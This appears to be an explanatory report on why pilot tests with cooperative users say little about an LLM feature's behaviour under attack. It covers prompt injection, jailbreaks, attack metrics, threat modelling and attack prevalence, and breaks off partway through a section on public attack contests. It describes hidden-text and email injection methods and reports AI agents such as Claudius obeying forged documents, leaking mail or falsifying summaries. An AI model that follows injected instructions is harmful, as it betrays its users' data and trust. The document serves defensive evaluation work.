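# How well tests on cooperative users predict an AI feature's behaviour under attack

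## Pilots, attacks and the parts of an AI feature

A pilot is a limited trial of a product with real users before general release. Companies that build features on large language models (LLMs), the text-producing programs behind products such as ChatGPT, run pilots to find out whether a feature does its job and whether people want to use it. The people in a pilot are usually employees or invited customers, and they want the feature to work. After release, the feature also receives hostile inputs, which someone has written or altered to make the feature do something its user or developer does not want. Whoever approves the release has to judge how well the pilot's results predict the feature's behaviour on hostile inputs.

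### Tay

Microsoft ran into this problem in March 2016 with Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States that learned from its conversations. The company already had a sister product in China, XiaoIce, with about 40 million users. *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), by Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, says the company built filters for Tay, ran user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot under various conditions, "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". Once the team felt comfortable with the results, it put Tay on Twitter. Within 24 hours, a group of users had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack. Tay posted racist and otherwise offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

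The user studies had tested whether people enjoyed talking to Tay, and XiaoIce's use had shown whether a chatbot of this type could hold a very large audience, though under unusual conditions. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, pointed out that XiaoIce learned from users on a heavily censored network, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried to teach it abuse. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* makes the same comparison, quoting a journalist who offered it as intuition, not as a finding. If the comparison is right, XiaoIce's 40 million users were weak evidence about how a chatbot would fare on Twitter, because the setting had removed most of the people who would have tried to abuse it.

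Lee wrote that Microsoft's team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not say what the oversight was, so outsiders cannot tell how easily a better test would have found it. According to Santa Clara University, experienced chatbot designers thought at the time that Microsoft had plainly failed to anticipate the takeover. Lee's own view, which is compatible with theirs, was that no developer can predict every misuse without trying the system in public and learning from mistakes.

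### One request through an email assistant

A modern AI feature has more parts than Tay had. Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads and answers email. It pilots the assistant with 1,000 employees over 50,000 sessions, where a session is one request and everything the assistant does to handle it. After release, the company expects 10 million sessions a month. The design is close to that of the simulated assistant in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a public attack contest with 839 participants.

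Suppose a user asks the assistant to find the supplier's latest email about a delivery date and to reply that the date suits.

1. The feature joins the user's request to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and passes both to the model.
2. The model, an LLM, calls a search tool. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs at the model's request.
3. The search tool returns the emails that match best. **An outsider's text enters here**, since anyone who knows the user's address can put an email into that mailbox.
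4. A filter, which is a separate and usually smaller program, checks each email for signs of an attack. If it flags one, it stops the request.
5. The model reads the emails, writes a reply and calls the send tool with a recipient and a text.
6. A permission check compares that call with fixed rules, for example that the assistant may use only this user's mailbox and may not attach files. It is ordinary code with no language model in it.
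7. The feature shows the user the recipient and the text and asks for confirmation. If the user agrees, the send tool runs.

The filter, the permission check and the confirmation request are defence layers. So is any training that teaches the model to disregard instructions that arrive in an email. These layers may have nothing to stop in a pilot among colleagues, so they need separate tests.

An attack that depends on sending an email has to get through the whole sequence. In the contest, about 29,000 distinct attack texts made the model call the send tool correctly, and about 3,000 of those also got past the defences. Other attacks have fewer defences to get past. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a workshop announcement written from planning notes. The notes put the start at 10 a.m., but an attacker adds an instruction to them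 and the announcement comes out with 11 a.m. In the email assistant, the equivalent would be a summary with a wrong delivery date. The model makes no suspicious tool call, so the permission check has nothing to compare and the user isn't asked to confirm anything. Only the filter and the model's training can stop the attack.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the system act against its user's wishes. It works because an LLM receives data and instructions as one stream of text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to this lack of separate channels.

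Older software had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the typed text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that LLMs may never have an equivalent fix, because a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. He calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has powers that an outsider can cause it to use. He thinks training and filters make this harder but do not rule it out.

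He also cites a design rule from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that an LLM processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person has. A stranger shouldn't be able to send mail from an employee's account, so an assistant shouldn't be able to either while it is reading a stranger's email. The invented assistant breaks this rule by design, because its job is to answer email from outside the company. Its permission check and confirmation request are meant to limit the damage.

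In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes inputs that get the model to break its developer's rules, for instance by drafting a fraudulent invoice that the developer has told it to refuse. The harm falls on whoever receives the invoice and on the company whose product wrote it. With prompt injection, NIST notes, the primary user is in many cases the victim. NIST sorts the possible damage into availability, integrity and privacy. A malicious email could stop the assistant from working, make it produce a false summary, or make it send the contents of the mailbox to a stranger.

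A commercial product has been vulnerable to this sort of privacy attack. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* documents a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an outsider extract data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking anything. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

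OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a reference that many security teams work from, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, but Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, calls the same grouping in a NIST taxonomy a misclassification. The distinction helps someone planning a release because the two attacks enter at different steps. A jailbreak arrives in the user's request at step 1, where a company can identify the account and close it, while an injected email arrives at step 3 from a person who may never have had an account.

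### Four quantities

Most of the vocabulary for measuring this comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *AgentDojo* provides a test environment with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, one of them an office workspace with email, calendar and files. It pairs these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases. Ordinary code checks whether the user's task got done and whether the attacker's did. It does this instead of an LLM judge, which would have been quicker to set up, because an injection that fools the assistant might also fool the judge.

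A pilot is a good way to measure task success on harmless inputs, which is the share of ordinary tasks that the feature completes when nobody is attacking it.

Task success under attack is the share of attack cases in which the feature still completes the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues also require that the attack had no side effects. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the measure more loosely, as whether the system can still fulfil the user's request. On that wording, an assistant that sent the right reply but also leaked the mailbox would count as a success, so the stricter version is better.

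The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal. Interpreting it requires knowing what the tester counted. AgentDojo counts cases, and for some results it tries several attacks on each case and counts the case as a successful attack if any of them works. Gong and colleagues allow three runs per sample and count the attack as successful if at least one run succeeds. The rate also depends on the attacker's goal. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, failed on 3.2% of samples when the attacks had fixed goals of the usual sort, and on 36.7% when the goal was an answer that looked right but contained an error.

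The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs or actions that a defence layer blocks or flags. In the email contest, the organisers tuned each classifier to keep this rate below 5%. If a filter with a 5% rate checked one harmless email in each of the assistant's 10 million monthly sessions, it would stop half a million harmless emails a month.

In AgentDojo, models' scores on harmless tasks were only loosely related to how often attacks on them succeeded. The models date from 2024 and have since been replaced, but the comparison is still instructive. GPT-4o completed 69.0% of harmless tasks and Claude 3 Opus 66.6%, a gap smaller than the margin of error. Attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases and against Claude 3 Opus in 11.3%. A buyer who saw only the harmless-task scores would have had no reason to expect this difference. Attacks on Command-R+, the weakest model tested,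 succeeded in about 1% of cases, but it also completed only a quarter of the harmless tasks. Weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injected instructions, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack.

A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the feature does very little, or that its defence refuses too much. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a defence that refuses too much can create a "false sense of security". When Debenedetti and colleagues added an injection detector to GPT-4o, attack success fell to about 8%, but task success under attack also fell, from 50.0% to 21.1%, because the detector raised too many false alarms and aborted the task each time it flagged something.

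The table shows the four quantities for the email assistant, using invented figures. The company runs 1,000 harmless requests and 500 attack scenarios once each. Each attack scenario is an ordinary request with one hostile email among the search results. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless requests in which the filter flags an email.

| Version of the assistant | Task success, harmless inputs | Task success under attack | Attack success rate | False alarm rate |
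|---|---|---|---|---|
| As piloted | 96% | 58% | 35% | 1% |
| Strict filter that stops the request | 75% | 7% | 4% | 23% |
| Strict filter that removes the flagged email and continues | 88% | 79% | 4% | 23% |

The piloted version has an excellent result in the first column but fails in more than a third of the attack scenarios. The strict filter in the second row fixes that, but it stops 23% of harmless requests and lets an outsider disable the assistant by sending one suspicious email. The version in the third row uses the same filter at the same setting, so its last two figures match those in the second row, but it leaves out the flagged email and answers from the rest. Whether 88% on harmless requests is good enough is a business decision that can't sensibly be made from the attack success rate alone.

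The pilot would have produced the 96% and the 1%. The figures between them in the first row come from attacks that the company had to write itself, and they describe only the attacks on its list. Even after a good pilot, the company needs to know before release how the emails that strangers send will differ from those its employees received, and how much 50,000 sessions without an incident can rule out. It also needs to know whether each defence layer works when triggered, and whether the assembled assistant withstands a person who keeps trying. And 35% of attacks could mean a handful of stolen mailboxes a month or many thousands, depending on how many attackers there are.

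## How hostile inputs differ from pilot inputs

In the pilot of the email assistant, employees asked for whatever their work required, and the assistant read whatever mail they had. Some of these inputs were probably strange enough to make it fail. An attack differs from the strange inputs that a longer pilot would eventually have included. Attackers choose inputs because they cause failures, revise them after seeing the defence, repeat and share them, deliver them through other people's content, and can hide the result from the user.

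### Five differences

A pilot contains each kind of input about as often as it comes up at work. Suppose an unusual table layout makes the assistant misread the delivery date, and one ordinary email in a million has that layout. If the assistant read one email in each of the 50,000 sessions, the pilot very probably missed the fault. The company could reasonably leave it alone if all emails were ordinary, since even at 10 million sessions a month it would affect only about ten of them a month. But an attacker who discovers the layout can put it in every email they send, so the fault's rarity in ordinary mail doesn't show how often it will occur under attack.

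When the assistant misunderstands a request, employees reword it until it works, so their inputs tend to get easier for the assistant, whereas an attacker rewords to make it fail. Anyone with an account on the released product can email themselves, ask the assistant for a summary, see which emails the filter stops and rewrite those. Participants in Abdelnabi and colleagues' email attack contest made 208,095 distinct submissions, an average of about 250 each. This sort of effort makes attacks more successful. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that attacks developed for a particular model succeeded far more often than the standard ones.

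An employee who gets a poor answer might try twice more and then write the email by hand. An attacker has less reason to stop, because a model's output varies from run to run and an email that fails today may work tomorrow. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, their average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Successful attacks also spread after release, because a spammer can send a text that works to every address on a list. During the pilot, a request that breaks the assistant stays with the employee who made it or ends up in a bug report.

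Some evidence suggests that attackers on the public web copy prompt injections from each other. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found 15,387 injections on web pages and servers, 95% of which came from 54 templates. Some of this repetition comes from a single site's owner putting the same line on every page, not from attackers sharing templates. But one template appeared on 1,018 hosts (a host is roughly one website). Khodayari and colleagues point out that defenders can use this repetition by looking for the most common templates first.

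The pilot mail came from colleagues, suppliers and newsletters, and few of the senders could have known that an AI system would read it. After release, some people will write mail for the model. PromptArmor, a security company, described an attack on Superhuman AI, a commercial email assistant, in which the user only asked for a summary of recent mail. One email, sent by the attacker, made the assistant send the contents of the others to the attacker. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that some injections may need no input from the user. This could happen with an assistant that sorts mail as it arrives. Choosing trustworthy people for a pilot only controls what they type and doesn't affect what strangers send them.

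A pilot also depends on its users to report what goes wrong. This works fairly well for ordinary errors, since someone who asks for a delivery date and gets a phone number will notice, but badly for attacks designed to escape notice. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint. The testers gave an email summariser some harmless emails and some that contained instructions in hidden text. The hidden text changed the summary in every run that included it, and the reader got no sign of tampering, as ReversingLabs noted in its account of the test. The summariser had no defences, so the result doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against a defended product.

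About 87% of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to human visitors. Most were in places that a browser never displays, such as the technical headers sent with a page, where a site owner might put a message for machines. Others were in tiny type or matched the background colour. In the email assistant, a line of white text on a white background could change the reported delivery date from the 3rd to the 13th. The user would see a fluent, plausible summary and might well rate it as helpful, which the company would count as a success.

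### A drive-through and a vending machine

Taco Bell's voice ordering system had a long trial with real customers. In July 2024 the chain's parent company, Yum! Brands (2024), announced that it would extend the system from just over 100 American drive-throughs to hundreds. It said it had tuned and tested the technology for more than two years, and that the benefits included better order accuracy, shorter waits and less work for staff. It did not mention misuse in the announcement, but may still have tested for it. The expansion was quick, since Restaurant Dive reported that only five Californian restaurants had tested the system in the first quarter of that year. Restaurant Dive also reported that the chain described customers' feedback as positive.

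By mid-2025 Taco Bell's AI ordering system was in more than 500 drive-throughs and had handled 2 million orders, according to United Nations University's *A Bold Leap into AI and a Quick Course Correction*. It had also become a source of comedy. In one video, a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water. Briefly's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* says that the order "seemingly crashed the system", while Ha (2025), in *Taco Bell is having second thoughts about relying on AI*, says that the customer wanted to bypass the AI and reach a human. On either account the order was hostile in the sense used here, because he did not want the system to fill it. Taco Bell's chief digital officer told the Wall Street Journal that the company was having an "active conversation" about when to use AI.

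This is weaker evidence than the headlines suggest. None of these accounts gives the number of customers who placed prank orders, and it may have been tiny among 2 million. Another popular clip showed a man getting angry because the system kept asking him to add drinks, an ordinary fault that a friendly customer could have met. The trial customers were also members of the public, unlike the employees in the email assistant's pilot. The case does show that a few unwanted orders can embarrass a company when people share them. No measure of average order accuracy would have predicted that the clips would be watched millions of times.

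The vending machine case is better documented. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let a version of Claude called Claudius run a small shop for its staff, where it chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the project's second phase Claudius became much better at "good-faith business interactions" and that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But staff who tried to fool it still could, and one persuaded it, without offering evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the shop's new AI chief executive.

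In mid-November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try the vending machine run by its AI, Claudius. The newspaper's Joanna Stern described the trial in an article that To Vima republished. While only a handful of colleagues were in the chat channel, Claudius kept strictly to its rules. The newspaper then admitted nearly 70 journalists. One reporter spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, after which it announced a day of free goods. Another cited a nonexistent company rule and demanded that it stop charging, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. The business started with $1,000, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

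After a week, Anthropic replaced Claudius with a version that used a newer model and answered to the AI chief executive. For a while this version refused discounts and special requests. Then the reporter who had invented the Soviet history adapted her attack to the new defence. She gave Claudius a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. Claudius passed the forgeries to the chief executive, the two AI agents discussed and accepted them, and everything was free again.

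Hostility probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the number of users rose at the same time. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the growing number of messages may have made Claudius lose track of its instructions, which could also happen with 70 honest customers. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the models it offers customers. Its own staff were not a purely cooperative control group either, since some of them had been trying to cheat the shop for months.

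Anthropic credits much of the improvement in the shop's results to better tools, procedures and prompts, but adds that colleagues had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. It later noticed that their attacks had slowed overall, so it turned to the newspaper. A company that keeps testing on the same employees may likewise see fewer incidents because the testers are bored, and wrongly conclude that the product has become safer.

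### Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written statement of who may attack, through which inputs, with what knowledge, how often and for what purpose. Listing the inputs is the easiest first step, because engineers can check the list against the code. For the email assistant, the list starts with the user's request, and each email adds the sender's name, the subject line, the visible message, any hidden formatting and any earlier messages quoted further down. An outsider can write or influence all of these parts of an email.

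Some inputs are easy to overlook because they don't look like messages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviewed 116 papers, describes a hostile document that alters an agent's long-term memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later. A tool from an outside supplier can also have hidden instructions in its description. The invented assistant keeps no memory between sessions and uses only the company's own tools, so its table doesn't need a row for either. The threat model should record that reason, because adding a memory feature later would make the table out of date.

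The next column is the attacker's aim. One input can serve several aims, so it helps to give each aim its own row. One of CAISI's five test attacks aimed to send an innocuous email to a stranger, while another aimed to copy the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Averaging the success rates of all five gives these outcomes equal weight. CAISI found a low success rate for stealing data but argued that the possible damage was still large enough to take seriously.

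When judging what an attacker knows, the company should assume that the attacker can buy the product and practise on it. Keeping the details secret gives only limited protection, because attacks can carry over from one setting to another. CAISI's testers developed attacks in a simulated office workspace and found that they also worked in simulated travel, banking and chat settings. The number of tries depends on how much each attempt costs and on what would make the attacker stop. Closing an account may stop a user, but a stranger can send another email from a new address at almost no cost. In the harm column, the company should record who loses what and whether anyone can undo the loss.

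The table applies this to the email assistant. Its entries are invented, like the assistant.

| Input | Attacker's aim | Knowledge | Tries | Harm if the attack works | Covered by the pilot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Get a fraudulent invoice drafted | Sees every answer and refusal | Many, until the company closes the account | Someone pays a false invoice | Partly: curious employees, but no fraudsters |
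| Visible text of an email | Get other emails sent to the attacker | Can practise on their own account | Thousands, almost free | Private mail leaks, and nobody can recall it | No |
| Hidden text in an email | Change a date or bank detail in a summary | Can practise on their own account | Thousands, almost free | The user acts on false information and may never find out | No |
| Sender's name and subject line | Pass for a supplier and receive the reply | Knows who the supplier is | A few per victim | A stranger gets the reply and can continue the deception | By chance: ordinary phishing |
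| Earlier messages quoted in a colleague's email | Bring in hostile text under a trusted name | Knows that staff forward mail | A few per victim | A leak or false summary, apparently caused by a colleague | No |
| Any text in an email | Set off the filter so that the assistant stops | Knows that there is a filter | One email may be enough | The user can't use the assistant until someone removes the email | Partly: false alarms had the same effect |
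| Marketing email | Get a product praised in summaries | Needs none | One mailing reaches many users | Summaries favour the advertiser | Unknown: nobody checked the newsletters |

The pilot did not fully cover any row. Phishing is marked as weak coverage because a phishing email may have reached an employee's mailbox without anyone recording how the assistant handled it. False alarms were more informative. Each time the filter wrongly stopped a request, the company could see what a user goes through when the assistant stops, but it learned nothing about how easily an outsider could cause this.

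Each row needs its own test because a defence that works for one may not work for another. For example, the confirmation request can stop a reply to a stranger but not a false summary.

### How common attacks are

A company deciding which rows to deal with first needs to know the prevalence of each attack, meaning the share of sessions in which the feature receives that kind of hostile input. Nobody has published this figure for a product like the invented one. The nearest evidence comes from searches of the public web, which count pages rather than sessions.

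The most complete count is by Khodayari and colleagues. They took about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 1.2 billion addresses. They searched the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and got 27,860 matches. Then they reviewed the matches, many of them in groups, and discarded tutorials, source code and news articles about the subject. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. (The larger total of 15,387 includes servers that they found through two specialist search engines. Those searches looked for injections directly, so they can't be used to estimate a rate.)

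Few of these injections were attempts at theft. Site owners had placed about four-fifths of the injections in the archive on their own pages. Many were meant to spoil the output of programs that copy web content, to forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 of the larger total were meant to promote a product, a source or a person. Only 13, on ten pages, were meant to extract private data. Even if all ten pages came from the archive, they would make up only one in 120 million of its pages. So the prevalence figure depends heavily on what one counts as hostile. An instruction to output random numbers would ruin a user's summary, but a threat model should list it separately from data theft.

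These texts also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models by asking for a summary of the page that contained the text. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in at most 1.1% when they received it in formats that kept its structure. Part of that gap arose because the longer formats were too long for some models to read. In six runs the model identified the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in the output does not prove that the attack failed.

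Google ran a similar search of several monthly editions of the same archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It matched known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people review the results. Most of what it found was pranks, promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated, and the example Google gave was evidently a site owner's experiment. The number of malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the absolute increase is unknown. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication.

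Both searches must have missed some attacks. The archive leaves out pages behind a login and most social media, and a search for known phrases finds only familiar wording. Khodayari and colleagues add that their search would miss injections in images, many in languages other than English, and any that a site shows only to AI agents. They present their count as a lower bound. Both searches are also likely to overrepresent careless attackers, because an attacker who rewrites a text until filters no longer recognise it also makes it harder for researchers to find.

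There seems to be no public count of this kind for email. Researchers can't search private mailboxes as they search the web, and a mail provider sees only the attacks that its own filters recognise. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don’t look like what you’re seeing in social media* says that the attacks in the headlines are often proofs of concept that nobody has seen in real use. Sublime Security sells email protection and has no obvious reason to play down the danger, but it gives no rate. The web figure is a poor substitute because an attack on a web page reaches an AI system only if the system visits that page, while an email goes straight to a chosen victim. Someone who wants the contents of a mailbox therefore has good reason to prefer email.

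As a rough illustration, if the assistant read one randomly chosen web page per session, and eight pages in a million contained an injection, it would encounter about 80 injections a month after release. We would expect it to encounter only 0.4 in the entire 50,000-session pilot.

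## What a clean pilot shows and what it cannot show

If hostile emails are about as rare as injections on web pages, the email assistant's pilot probably included none. The pilot was still worth running because it shows how often the assistant completes ordinary tasks, how many harmless requests the filter stops, what a session costs and how often people have to confirm something. These come up often enough for 50,000 sessions to measure them closely. A false alarm rate of 1% corresponds to about 500 stopped requests, and chance would rarely move that estimate by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The real margin is somewhat wider because sessions from the same employee resemble each other. If customers use the assistant as employees did, the filter will stop roughly 100,000 harmless requests a month, and the company can decide before release whether that is acceptable.

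Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined a program's operational profile as its inputs together with their relative frequencies. If testers draw their cases at random from that profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field. A pilot draws its cases from the profile of the people who take part, and Bishop (2002) says one of the main problems with reliability testing is that a result is specific to one profile. *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors* used randomly generated models of programs and found that errors in the estimates grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile, so the company can't assume that a small error in the profile will have only a small effect on the forecast.

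The company can correct for the difference between employees and customers. If customers ask for summaries twice as often as employees did, it can give the pilot's summary sessions twice the weight. Attackers are harder to account for because the theory treats inputs as arriving at random, and an attacker chooses them. In Musa and Ackerman's account of how a buyer should test delivered software, the test runs come from a profile that the buyer and supplier have agreed on, but nobody can agree on a profile with an attacker.

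### Prevalence times success rate

For an attack to do damage, a hostile input has to arrive and then it has to work. The rate of successful attacks is therefore a product:

successful attacks per session = attack prevalence × attack success rate

The number of successful attacks in a pilot is the number of attempts multiplied by their success rate. A pilot measures only this total, and only if somebody notices each success. A pilot without incidents may mean that the defences are good or that nobody attacked.

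A pilot with no successful attacks puts an upper limit on the rate of successful attacks per session. If that rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − r)^n, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n sessions without a successful attack, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50,000 sessions, the limit is 0.00006, or 0.006% per session. At 10 million sessions a month, a rate just under that limit would still produce almost 600 successful attacks.

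Even this limit holds only if the sessions are independent, and they may not be. An attacker who targets a mailbox may affect many of its owner's sessions, while other employees never receive a hostile email. In the extreme case, whether an attack succeeds depends entirely on the mailbox, and the pilot provides 1,000 independent observations instead of 50,000. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the share of mailboxes that suffer a successful attack over a period like the pilot's.

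If one session in 100,000 includes an attack, the pilot would include 0.5 attacks on average, with a 61% chance of none. An assistant that fails against every attack would therefore probably have a clean pilot, meaning one without a successful attack, and there would then be about 100 successful attacks a month after release. The table compares this case with three others, assuming that attacks are as common after release as during the pilot.

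| Attack prevalence | Attack success rate | Successes expected in the pilot | Chance of a clean pilot | Successes per month after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 sessions | 100% | 0.05 | 95% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 sessions | 100% | 0.5 | 61% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 sessions | 1% | 0.005 | 99.5% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 sessions | 1% | 0.5 | 61% | 100 |

The second and fourth rows give identical results, both in the pilot and after release, but the company would want to respond to them differently. The assistant in the second row has no working defence, and adding one could prevent nearly all the damage. The assistant in the fourth row already stops 99 attacks in 100, so the main risk is that attackers will improve. If they found a way to succeed half the time, successful attacks would rise from 100 a month to 5,000. Attacks may also become more common once strangers know about the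 assistant.

A clean pilot is some evidence that the assistant stops attacks, but very little for an exercise that occupied 1,000 people. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that the assistant stops no attacks (the second row) and that it stops 99% of them (the third row). A clean pilot is 1.6 times as likely if the assistant stops 99% of attacks as if it stops none, so the manager should raise the probability of the better case from 50% to 62%.

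A longer pilot would not help much either. At one attack in 100,000 sessions, the company would need 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing even one, and it would learn little about the success rate from a single attack. Measuring a success rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes some 450 attacks. Collecting that many would take about 45 million sessions, or four and a half months of the full public service. Testers can write 450 attacks in much less time.

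*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that although we can observe a successful attack on a system, we can't establish that none will ever happen, however long the system has run without incident. Herley recommends that claims about future events name a period. For example, "fewer than ten successful attacks in the first month" can be refuted, provided that the company can detect the attacks. The rule of three can also give a refutable claim, because it concerns a stated number of sessions under stated conditions. That no longer holds when someone quotes the 0.006% without the conditions.

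Herley's argument also limits what the security team can claim. He used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. He argues that nobody can refute the claim that a protection is necessary, so organisations keep finding reasons to add protections and never find one to remove any. A clean pilot doesn't prove that the assistant is unsafe, and the objection "you can't prove it is safe" would apply to every release. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes a workable middle position, in which security claims develop by counterexample, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. The company states what it believes the assistant will withstand, and people try to refute that claim. When they succeed, the company revises the claim or the assistant.

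### Carrying a pilot result over to attackers

A pilot's failure rate puts an upper bound on the failure rate under attack if attackers' inputs are similar enough to the pilot's. If no input is more than w times as likely in an attack as in the pilot, the failure rate under attack is at most w times the pilot's.

To see why, write P(x) for the probability of input x in the pilot, Q(x) for its probability in an attack, and f(x) for the chance that the assistant fails when it receives x. Adding up over all inputs gives:

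failure rate in the pilot = sum of P(x) × f(x)

failure rate under attack = sum of Q(x) × f(x)

Since Q(x) is never more than w × P(x), each term in the second sum is at most w times the matching term in the first, so the second sum is at most w times the first. This argument works only if f(x) is the same in both settings, so it doesn't apply if the company changes the model or the tools in between.

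If the pilot's failure rate is the 0.006% given by the rule of three, at most 0.06% of attacks succeed when w = 10, which most companies would accept for a product of this kind. When w = 10,000, the limit is 60%, which is too high to be reassuring.

An assistant can reach these limits, so they are not too cautious. For example, an assistant might handle ordinary emails perfectly but fail on 60% of emails with one odd layout, which appears in one pilot email in 10,000. It would then fail on 0.006% of pilot emails. If attackers used the layout in one email in 1,000, ten times as often as in the pilot, it would fail on 0.06% of their emails. If they used it in every email, it would fail on 60%.

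A w of 10 is plausible for a change of customers. An accountancy firm might receive ten times as many invoices as the employees in the pilot did, and the assistant's record with invoices would still be some evidence of how it would perform there. For attackers, w can be far larger. With the rare table layout described earlier, it could reach a million, and the calculated limit on the failure rate would be 6,000%. Any w above about 16,700 gives a limit of more than 100%, which doesn't rule out any failure rate.

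If an input could not have occurred in the pilot, P(x) is zero and no value of w is large enough. Most serious attacks are of this kind. For example, an attacker may revise an email 200 times until the assistant follows its instructions, and colleagues don't send each other emails like that. The pilot's failure rate would be the same whether the assistant failed on such emails every time or never.

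Grouping inputs gets round this only if the assistant fails no more often on the attackers' inputs in a group than on the pilot's. The pilot contained plenty of emails with hidden formatting, since newsletters are full of it, so w may be small for that group. But attackers look for the emails in the group on which the assistant fails most.

Conventional software offers a better way of grouping, by segment of code. Bishop's method adjusts a worst-case limit on the failure rate according to how often each segment runs under the new profile, and in some cases it gives a maximum failure rate for any profile. This method is of little use for an LLM, because much the same code runs whichever email it reads. The differences that matter are in the text and in the billions of numbers the model learned in training.

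A company that relies on the operational profile can put its effort in the wrong place. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, recommends allocating development resources to functions according to how much they are used. This makes sense for ordinary faults, because a fault in a popular function affects more people. But a company that followed the advice literally would test the least-used functions least, and an attacker can run those functions as often as they like.

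### Whether a more capable model is harder to attack

Even if a pilot includes no attacks, it shows how capable the assistant is. One could argue that a model that understands its user's request well should also understand that a stranger's email has no authority to change it. If more capable models were also more resistant to attack, a high score on ordinary tasks would be indirect evidence of security.

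In the 2024 AgentDojo results, though, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Two much larger contests have since produced data on more models. Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests with prize money, hosted both.

The first ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on AI agents built on 22 models. An agent here is a model that can use tools over several steps. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with a set of simulated tools, rules for the agent to follow and a goal for the attacker. In one, the agent managed a calendar, and the attacker could try to make it delete the user's appointments by planting text in a listing of local events. Programs and other LLMs judged the results, and participants could appeal,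 ultimately to staff of the UK AI Security Institute.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers got each model to misbehave in every way they tried on it. The average success rate was 5.7% when the attacker was the user and 27.1% when the attacker planted text in something the agent read. The scenarios differed between the two routes, which may explain some of the gap. Both rates were calculated per user session, so they don't match the 3.4% of all attempts that succeeded.

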